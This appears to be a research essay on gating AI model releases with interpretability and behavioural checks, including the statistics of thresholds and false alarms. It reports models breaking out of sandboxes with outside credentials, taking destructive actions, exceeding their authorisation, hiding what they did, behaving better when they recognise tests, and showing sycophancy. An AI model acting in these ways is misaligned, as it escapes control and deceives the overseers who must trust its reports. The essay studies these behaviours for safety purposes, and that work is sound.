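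Anthropic doubts that the model was trying to fool anyone. Recognising a test may instead remind it of its ethical principles. When steered, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. Even if this explanation is right, tests would make the model look safer than it is, because real situations might not provide the same reminder.

Outside opinion was divided on how much this mattered. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to it recognizing that it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thought this was not the main cause, because the model had also improved on tests that looked just like ordinary use. That argument is reasonable, but it applies best to everyday requests, because a company is unlikely to have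 many tests of high-stakes misconduct that a model could not tell from the real thing. Anthropic concluded that even perfectly understanding how the model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough.

### From one audit to routine monitoring

Anthropic recommended that such audits become standard, and it has continued to examine models' internals for its own releases. Its later work has focused more on evaluation awareness and suspicious episodes in transcripts than on the open-ended comparison of checkpoints that began the Sonnet 4.5 audit. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored features while the model deceived by omission, and again tried suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

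In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that using steering to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested made it somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on other tests. This may mean that the model would also help with misuse more often in real use, where nothing suggests a test. Or considering whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model recognises suspicious requests, including real ones, in which case steering removed a safeguard that also works in deployment. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, remarked that this should not be very hard to test. According to the same post, steering reduced the awareness that the model put into words but had much less effect on the awareness it did not state. If so, the experiment could understate how much the model's behaviour depends on that awareness.

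Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with directions built from pairs of prompts. The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, but still modest. A release gate requires this kind of comparison across releases, which was possible because Anthropic had kept the same three directions. But representation drift could also account for the slightly larger effect.

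Anthropic moved some of the monitoring into training with Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited group in the spring of 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online set of notes on the model's system card, describes an SAE trained about two-thirds of the way through the layers of one post-training checkpoint. It included features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. According to *Section 4b* of the notes, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from training and picked out those where such a feature was in the top 1% of its range. It then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

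Flagging the top 1% of transcripts for each feature helps reviewers choose which to read, since nobody can read them all. It would not work as a release gate without a fixed standard. If the cut-off is set from the current model's own transcripts, the system flags 1% of them for each feature, whether the model is honest or deceptive. To compare two checkpoints, the developer would have to set the cut-off from the old checkpoint's transcripts and count how many of the new one's exceed it.

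The same internal methods indicated that Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of the behavioural test transcripts. The model also mentioned tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, though *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same notes, attributes this mainly to more refusals and to how the model phrased them. The number of mentions can therefore rise even if the model's reasoning about tests has changed little, which is one reason to measure its awareness internally as well.

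Two Anthropic results from the summer of 2026 show what internal evidence can add to a transcript. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its activations indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests had already caught the actions, but the internal evidence can help developers choose a response, since teaching a model that an action is wrong would not help much if it already represents the action that way. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest, but the company considered the trend worth watching.

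### More awareness and less misbehaviour

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, one model with two levels of safeguards, on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain the model, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

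Anthropic also looked inside its models to measure their awareness of being tested. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's activations connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

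Awareness of being watched may not be why Mythos 5.2 stays in the sandbox, because it doesn't explain the other models' results well. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, yet Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Something else must account for most of that difference. However, the awareness scores come from the audits, not the sandbox tests, so the two models' awareness may have differed more in the sandbox than the scores suggest.

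cheema objects that the 43% gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that suspects a test may behave better, or it may decide that nothing real is at stake and behave worse, and both would count towards the 43%. Measuring the effect requires some estimate of what the model would have done without the suspicion. The inhibition experiment on Sonnet 4.5 at least attempted this, so in one respect the 2025 audit was more informative than the newer score.

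A small outside experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), tested whether telling a model about a test changes how often it cheats. In an environment that offered a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Without the sentence, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than Fable 5.1, so part of the improvement may not depend on being told about a test, although the model could have suspected one anyway. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

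### What held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the clearest recent case of a developer withholding a finished model because of how it tends to behave. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used external tools and services without asking.

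These faults were all in what the model did and told people, and neither account mentions a check on its activations. OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Behavioural tests were enough to stop the release, though an internal comparison could have helped find the cause.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra with some similar weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from the system card in which OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. The model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI disclosed both findings, and neither the modest decline in candour nor the rise in evaluation awareness was enough to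 block the release.

Anthropic also appears to have based its decisions on behaviour and capabilities. Its account of the decision to release Sonnet 4.5 discusses dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and the safeguards they require, but mentions no check on the model's internals that it had to pass. The alignment assessment relied on "the preponderance of the evidence", which included the internal experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models had done things that outsiders could verify. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

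It is unclear whether any developer has blocked or delayed a release because of an internal signal alone. The two cases with the most public detail, the Sonnet 4.5 audit and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, are not examples of this.

### Whether internal evidence can stop a release

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that the uses of interpretability in system cards were experimental and not load-bearing, meaning that release decisions did not rest on them. "Experimental" may now be a little out of date, because Anthropic has since built internal monitoring into its training and audits. But judging by what the companies have published, release decisions still don't seem to rest on interpretability.

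There is reason to expect this to continue. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, argues that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to persuade decision-makers. An executive can read a transcript in which a model deletes incriminating files and see what is wrong. A rise in feature 462980, which Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content", would be as alarming only if the executive trusted the SAE, the label and the inference from the label to how the model tends to behave. Even specialists have reason to doubt these, since suspicious features can also rise after harmless training. People who want to launch on time will find an innocent explanation, and it will often be correct. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite concerns from its own expert testers, which were far easier to understand than a feature plot.

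The argument for giving internal evidence more weight is that a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. A company that acts only after seeing misbehaviour may then delay for a long time if its tests can't elicit any. Redwood Research itself holds that audits are weak evidence if models often know they are being audited and can act accordingly. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company explained that the model had clearly recognised all three as tests and that it did not trust the results to represent real situations.

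Redwood's argument about what evidence people will act on is compatible with the argument that a model's ability to recognize tests limits what those tests can reveal. If both are right, the evidence that persuades people is the kind that a model that can recognize tests is least likely to provide.

A middle position is to investigate the model's behaviour when an internal check raises a concern, and to base the release decision mainly on the findings. Anthropic did something close to this with Sonnet 4.5, designing the steering experiments after the diff and the model's own remarks pointed to evaluation awareness. Those experiments produced transcripts that anyone can read, including the one with the poisoned villages. An executive could still object that the researchers had tampered with the model to get them. Misbehaviour by the unaltered model in a better test would be more convincing,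 and internal methods may help developers build one, since Anthropic suggests using them to judge how good an evaluation is. For example, a developer could rewrite a honeypot until the feature for fake content no longer activates, then run it again without steering. The model might still suspect that the scenario was fake, because other features may represent that suspicion.

Under the middle position, the internal signal only has to be right often enough to justify the extra testing. A false alarm leads to a few days of extra work rather than a cancelled release. This seems a sensible use of the methods available now.

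This approach has two weaknesses. One is that the investigation depends on someone deciding that an alarm is serious, and people can come to treat small changes as routine. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that Anthropic now argues that a new model is safe by listing what has changed since the last assessment. He approves of this but worries that the company will keep dismissing small changes until the original argument no longer holds. A rise in evaluation awareness from 35% to 43% is easy to dismiss in this way.

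The other weakness is that the investigation may find nothing, perhaps because the model also detected that the new tests were tests. The developer then has only the internal signal as evidence. How strong that signal must be to block the release depends on how bad a needless delay would be compared with a harmful release.

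## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of errors

Two numbers describe how well a gate works. Sensitivity is the share of harmful updates that the gate blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless updates that it blocks. Both are necessary because a gate that rejects everything never lets a fault through but is still worthless, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out in a discussion of automated checks on AI agents. To estimate how likely a blocked update is to be harmful, the developer also needs the base rate, the share of all updates that are harmful.

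### What an alarm means

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5% of updates carry a harmful shift in values, and that the gate has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. This is what would happen to 1,000 updates:

| | Gate blocks | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The gate blocks 135 updates, of which 40 are harmful, so an alarm means about a 30% chance of harm. It passes 865, of which 10 are harmful, so a pass means about a 1.2% chance. Most alarms are false because harmless updates are 19 times as common as harmful ones. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 8 here, and the odds were low to begin with:

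$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.80}{0.10}=\frac{8}{19}.$$

A method can therefore perform much better in tests than in use. In the experiments of Nghiem and colleagues, 46% of the test checkpoints were dangerous, and 98% of the seven-vector monitor's alarms were correct. If only 5% of checkpoints were dangerous and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, 72% of its alarms would be correct. That figure is uncertain because the checkpoints came from few training runs. The monitor's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 4.4%, which would put the share of correct alarms anywhere from 93% to 54%. For the evil vector alone, the same drop in dangerous checkpoints would reduce the share of correct alarms from 77% to 17%.

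In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) found the same problem in ordinary software checks. Xu screened 13 checks on an AI agent that builds interactive artifacts, to see which were good enough to block its output automatically. The best one fired on 27% of broken builds and 5% of acceptable ones. If one build in ten were broken, that check would raise more false alarms (4.3% of all builds) than true ones (2.7%).

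The 5% base rate in the example is invented, and the real figure is hard to estimate because a developer learns that an update was harmful only if somebody notices. The 80% is also a simplification, since a gate catches large shifts more often than small ones. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured this for a behavioural test by fine-tuning open models on medical advice in which a known share of the answers were subtly harmful. One measure was how often a model declined resources and influence that it didn't need. A Qwen model trained on 25% harmful answers declined 4.7 percentage points less often than one trained only on good answers, but the test could reliably detect only drops of at least 8 points. At 50% harmful answers, the drop was 15 points.

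"Reliably" here means 80% of the time. To catch the same drop 95% of the time, Kaplan's test would need about two-thirds more questions. A developer can therefore reduce misses without accepting more false alarms, as long as the errors come from having too few measurements.

### When to block

Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of blocking a harmless update and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of releasing a harmful one. If the probability of harm is $p$, blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and releasing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is cheaper when $p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

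$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block an update when its chance of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. In the example, the developer should therefore block an update that sets off the alarm, which has a 30% chance of harm, and release one that passes.

People will disagree about how bad each kind of error is. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, whereas a model that sabotaged research inside its own company might do irreversible damage. But the developer often doesn't need an exact cost ratio. With the gate in the example, it makes sense to block on an alarm and release on a pass for any ratio between about 2.4 and 85, so someone who puts the ratio at 5 would make the same decision as someone who puts it at 50. Below 2.4, even an alarm isn't reason enough to block. Above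 85, even a pass isn't reason enough to release, and the developer needs a better gate before it can ship anything.

The base rate can matter more than the cost ratio. If only 1% of updates were harmful, an update that set off the alarm would have a 7.5% chance of being harmful, which is below the 9% line. Someone who thinks harmful shifts are that rare could accept the ten-to-one ratio and still want to release the model after an alarm.

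The cost ratio also helps decide how sensitive the gate should be. This table shows three thresholds for an invented gate, again for 1,000 updates with 50 harmful ones. The last three columns give the total cost of the errors, measured in needless blocks, when a miss costs as much as 2, 10 or 50 needless blocks.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Needless blocks | Misses | Cost at 2:1 | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 50:1 |
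|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 2% | 19 | 20 | 59 | 219 | 1,019 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 95 | 10 | 115 | 195 | 595 |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 285 | 2.5 | 290 | 310 | 410 |

Each threshold gives the lowest weighted total of errors at one of the three ratios. Here the disagreement between the reviewers who favour 5:1 and those who favour 50:1 matters, because they would choose different thresholds.

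Companies face a similar choice when they decide how dangerous a model may be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the acceptable level of risk, from capability thresholds, which limit what a model may be able to do. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advise companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A developer could likewise use the cost rule to choose a cut-off for the gate's shift score, and then decide by the score without estimating a new probability of harm for every candidate.

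### Testing many features at once

The arithmetic so far assumes one signal per update, but a crosscoder or an SAE produces thousands. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 independent features and sets each threshold so that a harmless update exceeds it 1% of the time. A harmless update will then set off ten false alarms on average, and the chance that it sets off none is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. A gate that blocks on any alarm would block almost every update. Real features often change together, so some harmless updates would set off no alarms and others dozens, though the average would still be ten.

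The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the rate at 1% for the whole gate, the developer would allow each feature only 0.001%. This makes misses much more likely. Suppose a feature's shifts under harmless updates follow a bell curve, and a harmful update adds three standard deviations to the shift. The developer would catch the harmful update 75% of the time with a threshold at the 1% level, but only 10% of the time at the 0.001% level.

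*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes a less severe correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among everything flagged. For each feature, the researcher computes the probability that a shift at least as large would occur by chance, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. With 1,000 features and a permitted share of 10%, the limit is 0.0001 for the smallest probability, 0.0002 for the second smallest, and so on. The researcher finds the last probability that is below its limit and flags every feature up to that point. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different technique with the same aim, and limits the expected share of false findings among its 129 to 10%.

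A reviewer could work well with a list like that, since it would contain only about 13 false leads. It is less suitable for blocking a release automatically, because statistical corrections deal only with changes that appear by chance, and nearly every harmless update also causes real changes. The gate might correctly detect a change in a feature for tables and block the release over it. Even a real change in an alarming feature may not matter. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past faults that appears only in the fine-tuned model, and note that finding it doesn't show that the model uses it.

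*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the largest difference in any feature with the largest differences that arise by chance. The researchers estimated the latter by shuffling the data 200 times and recording the largest difference each time. These averaged 1.43, and none came near the real value of 31.55. The method doesn't require the features to be independent. A developer could similarly record the largest shift in each of a set of harmless updates, and block a candidate only if its largest shift is unusual by comparison. The developer would first have to scale every feature by how much it normally varies, or the noisiest one would set the threshold for all the others.

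Testing fewer things is simpler. The seven-vector monitor combines seven readings into one prediction, so it performs only one test per checkpoint. But the developer would then have to leave the open search for unnamed traits to a reviewer who cannot block a release on that search's results alone.

### Finding out how much harmless updates vary

All of these methods need a reference distribution, which shows how much the signal moves when nothing has gone wrong. The easiest way to start is to compare a model with itself. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) did this with a behavioural gate for a business-analysis agent. Ren and Ahn randomly split the agent's users into two halves 4,000 times and ran the gate as if the halves had used different versions. A standard test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a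 few heavy users could shift the results. When they grouped the exchanges by user and set the thresholds using half of the splits, seven measures together raised a false alarm in 4.5% of the remaining splits.

Ren and Ahn then planted faults in the records to see what the corrected gate could catch. The agent normally failed on 3.6% of exchanges, and this rate had to rise to 6.8% before the gate detected the change 80% of the time. They conclude that the gate catches only large regressions at the agent's current traffic.

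The same mistake can occur in an internal check if its prompts resemble one another. A thousand prompts made by rewording 30 questions don't provide a thousand independent readings. For this reason, Kaplan, who used six wordings of each question, grouped all the wordings of a question together when calculating the uncertainty.

Comparing a model with itself reveals only measurement noise, as in the test that Kassem and colleagues ran on two identical copies of Llama. Training adds more variation because some choices, such as the order of the examples, are random. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned five copies of each model on the same data and changed only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Testing on more prompts wouldn't reduce this variation, since it only measures one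 training run more precisely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) warns that error bars calculated from test samples can understate the differences between runs.

The developer also needs to know how the signal responds to different kinds of harmless training. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built thresholds from such training for a behavioural measure, the share of multiple-choice questions on which a model picked the misaligned answer. They fine-tuned each model on six harmless sets of questions and answers, on subjects such as astronomy, law and music theory. For each kind of misbehaviour, they took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the six shifts and set the threshold at

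$$\tau=\mu+K\sigma.$$

To choose $K$, they repeatedly calculated the threshold from three of the harmless sets and tested it on the other three. They used the smallest $K$ that kept false alarms to 5% or less on average. They also required the shift to be statistically significant, but a significance test alone would have been too sensitive. With 200 questions and 20 answers to each, a shift of half a percentage point could be significant and still be too small to matter.

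The same formula would work for a trait vector. Suppose harmless updates move the flattery reading by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.015, and $K$ is 3. The threshold is then 0.065, and a candidate that moves the reading by 0.11 fails.

The threshold has to reflect the kind of training as well as how far it moves the model. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can move a model most of the distance that harmful fine-tuning does. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a case in which harmless training moved a model's representations further than training that restored harmful capabilities. A threshold based on total movement would get both cases wrong.

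### Why thirty harmless updates are not enough

Suppose a developer's gate raises no false alarms on 30 harmless updates. If the true false-alarm rate were $f$, the chance of this would be $(1-f)^{30}$, which is 5% when $f$ is 9.5%. So the developer can't rule out a rate near 10%. Xu did the same calculation for misses, using a check meant to detect blank output. The check caught none of 90 blank builds, so its sensitivity could still be as high as 3.3%.

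To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 harmless updates without an alarm. A company that ships one update a month would take 25 years to collect them. It could train extra models for this, but researchers already find repeated training expensive at much smaller scales. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) bases most of its results on one trained model each, because retraining a model costs much more than testing it again. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses five training runs for models of up to 20 billion parameters and one for models of 70 billion.

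Small harmless fine-tunes like those in *Alignment Forecasting* are probably the realistic option for setting the threshold, because they take far less computation than a full update. But a full update changes many things at once and may move the signal further. If it does, the threshold will produce more false alarms than the developer expected.

Past releases avoid this problem, but somebody has to decide that they were harmless. If nobody had complained about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI might have counted its shift as normal variation and raised the threshold accordingly. Even a little contamination can make a reference set fail. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that a probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts when 1% of its calibration set was deliberately contaminated.

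A reference distribution can go out of date, as a probe's threshold can. In the worst case the same researchers found, an ordinary update raised the false-alarm rate at the old threshold from 1% to 15%. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels.

Scores also depend on test conditions. Kaplan found that readings from the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points depending on the server. Switching off step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect. With reasoning on, a Qwen model trained on 75% harmful medical advice scored within 1.2 points of the model trained only on good advice, well within the noise. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower. The internal readings, taken with reasoning off, had moved steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. A developer who tested behaviour only with reasoning on would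 have passed this model, and customers who turned reasoning off to save money would have got the lower-scoring behaviour.

### What a false alarm costs

At the rates in the first example, a company that tests 20 candidates a year would see about one harmful update and two false alarms. Each false alarm delays a release while staff look for a fault that doesn't exist. If they retrain the model, they have little to guide them, and the new version may be worse.

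A false alarm can also do harm by keeping customers on the previous model when that model is more dangerous. For instance, blocking Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its feature for fake content was stronger than Sonnet 4's would have kept Sonnet 4 in use, although Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often on Anthropic's honeypots.

People may also learn to ignore the gate. In the example, seven alarms in ten are false, and staff who have investigated several false alarms will reasonably expect the next one to be false too. If they dismiss half of all alarms without investigating properly, the gate's effective sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. Its measured sensitivity would stay at 80%, so the developer might not notice. Each false alarm weakens the response to later alarms, so a developer that considers one release at a time will probably overlook this harm.

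The developer bears most of the cost of false alarms, in lost sales and staff time, while users and the public bear much of the harm from a miss. Even a well-meaning company may therefore choose a lower cost ratio than the public would. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and this difference in who bears the losses is a good reason to involve them. Outsiders would also have to check which baseline the company uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many organisations now judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, and that developers choose different baselines. Comparing each candidate only with the previous release is one such choice.

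### Blocking, investigating or using judgement

A hard block, which stops every candidate above the threshold, is predictable and hard to argue with. But if it relied on only one test, 95 of the 135 blocks in the example would be unnecessary.

The developer could instead investigate each alarm and block the release only if a second test confirms it. Suppose the second test also has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and makes errors independently of the first. Needless blocks fall from 95 to about 10, but misses rise from 10 to 18, because the second test clears eight harmful updates that the first test caught. At a cost ratio of 10:1, the eight extra misses cancel almost all of the saving from fewer needless blocks, even before counting the cost of the second tests.

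Investigation works better if the developer also makes the gate stricter, since an alarm no longer blocks a release by itself. The strict threshold from the earlier table, followed by the same second test, would produce about 29 needless blocks and 12 misses. The total cost would fall from 195 to about 149, plus the cost of investigating about 333 updates. The change is worthwhile if an investigation costs less than about a seventh as much as a needless block. However, a model that recognises both tests as tests could pass both for the same reason, which would increase the number of misses.

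A limited release is another graded response. Suppose that giving the model only to a small, closely watched group makes a miss a tenth as harmful. A miss is then as bad as a needless block, rather than ten times as bad, and the threshold for blocking the limited release rises from a 9% chance of harm to 50%. An update with a 30% chance of harm could then go to that group but not to everyone. This helps only with harms that the group would notice and report. The early users of the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, and a model deployed inside the company could do serious damage without reaching any customers.

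Reviewers who decide case by case can use evidence that nobody anticipated when setting the threshold. They might know, for example, that the update included thousands of stories about villains, which would explain a stronger feature for villainy. But when a launch date is close and they have already seen the score, they can nearly always find some explanation like this. OpenAI relied on this kind of judgement when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o. Judgement seems safer for deciding what to investigate than for excusing a candidate that has failed the check.

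### Fixing the rule before seeing the result

Researchers guard against this temptation by registering their criteria in advance. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a gate designed to block false improvements, which are model updates that look better but aren't, and evaluates it on clinical data. The pre-registered criterion required the 95% upper bound on the rate of false improvements among accepted updates to be below 10%. A developer could apply a similar standard to its false-alarm rate, and a test of 30 harmless updates with no alarms would only just meet it.

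A company under commercial pressure is more likely to find a reason to move the threshold than to announce that it is ignoring its gate. The reason may be sound. For instance, an unusually large update could be expected to move every reading further. But if the company accepts such reasons only after a candidate has failed, it will tend to make corrections that help candidates pass and overlook equally good ones that would make them fail.

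The developer can commit to a procedure for setting the cut-off rather than to a permanent number, because ordinary updates can make an old cut-off badly wrong. Before training starts, it would write down the cost ratio, the target false-alarm rate, the reference updates and any allowance for the size of the update. It would then recalculate the cut-off from the reference updates before anyone sees the candidate's score. If staff later find a good reason to change the procedure, the change would apply from the next candidate. The developer should also count every attempt to pass the check, since the error rates above assume that each update is tested only once.

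The procedure must also cover checks that fail to run. In four samples that Xu examined, the system skipped its tests on 144 of 895 broken builds, because it had classified them as unsafe to probe, and on only 1 of 972 acceptable builds. It recorded every skipped test as a pass. An internal gate could fail in the same way if the SAE could not reconstruct a candidate's activations and the software reported no alarming features. The developer should treat such a result as missing and hold the release until somebody has found the cause.

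Some overrides will still be justified, because many alarms are likely to be false. The developer could require a written reason for each override and approval from someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. It could then monitor how the released models behave. If the overridden alarms nearly always prove false, the developer has evidence for a more lenient threshold and can adopt one before it tests the next candidate.

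## Why rejecting a model differs from training it to pass

A developer whose model fails the check will still want to release something, so it will change the training and try again. It could add the check to the loss, so that every update pushes the model towards passing. Or it could keep the check out of training, discard the failed model, and train others in different ways until one passes. Both methods end with a model that has passed the same check, but a short calculation published in March 2025 shows that the two passes may deserve very different amounts of trust.

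### Drawing again until a model passes

The developer in the argument has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the values its makers intended. Most of the ideas are bad, so if the developer picks one at random, the resulting model has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the developer uses the test only for selection. It trains a model, discards it if it fails, draws another idea, and stops at the first pass. Out of 100 models, 10 would be aligned, and 9 of those would pass. The other 90 would be misaligned, and 9 of those would pass too. Bayes' rule gives

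$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.18}=50\%.$$

The test has raised the chance from 10% to 50%. Because 18% of models pass, the developer should expect to train about 5.6 models (1/0.18) to get one that passes.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss. The argument assumes that for any misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with nearly the same weights that passes. Since training changes the weights in small steps, it may reach a misaligned model that passes before it reaches an aligned one. If this always happens, every model passes, and the share of aligned ones stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but this half of the argument is a guess about how training behaves.

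One analogy for the difference involves two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first person who succeeds probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Both donors use the same test, but the poster gives people who don't speak French a reason to prepare for it.

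Selection helps much less if good ideas are rarer and the test is worse. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing the test raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. Passing seven tests of that quality would raise the chance to 56% if the tests' errors were independent. But if aligned models passed each test 80% of the time and misaligned ones 40%, only about one model in 270 would pass all seven, and no company could afford to train that many large models.

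### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The 50% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, each with a 10% chance. Real attempts are less independent than that, because two training runs may differ only in a few settings, and the people who propose the ideas read one another's work. If they share a mistaken assumption, all their ideas may fail.

As an illustration, suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, each idea works 20% of the time. In the other, no idea ever works. The average is still 10%, and the test is as accurate as before. A pass in the hopeful world comes from an aligned model 69% of the time, and a pass in the hopeless world never does. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either world, so the chance that its model is aligned is

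$$\frac12\times\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}+\frac12\times0\approx35\%.$$

A pass on the first attempt would still mean a 50% chance of alignment, because first-attempt passes are more common in the hopeful world. Each failure makes the hopeless world more likely, so the chance falls to 38% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt and to 21% if it comes on the tenth. A developer who reports only that the released model passed, and not how many attempts failed, therefore leaves out much of the evidence.

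Some correlation is harmless. If nearly every training idea works, the developer will probably be fine without the test, and if none does, the test can only show that it should stop. Selection is most useful when some ideas work and others don't. The release gate would then help the developer choose between ways of training, as well as decide whether to release a particular candidate.

### When training on the test can win

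A published reply to the argument points out that training on a test may also change how many models are aligned in the first place. The reply calls the test a proxy, a measurement that correlates with alignment without being the same thing. Ordinary training already contains many proxies, such as a reward for answers that human graders approve of, so a developer can't avoid training on all of them. The reply compares the choices by writing Bayes' rule separately for each training regime $r$, with $A$ for aligned and $T$ for passing the test:

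$$\frac{P(A\mid T,r)}{P(\neg A\mid T,r)}=\frac{P(T\mid A,r)}{P(T\mid\neg A,r)}\times\frac{P(A\mid r)}{P(\neg A\mid r)}.$$

The left side is the odds that a passing model is aligned. The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. The last fraction, the prior odds, is the odds that a model is aligned before the test. In the original example, selection gives odds of $9\times\frac19=1$, or a 50% chance that a passing model is aligned. Training on the test may reduce the likelihood ratio, but a passing model is still more likely to be aligned than under selection if training raises the prior odds by a larger factor.

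This table applies the formula to five invented cases:

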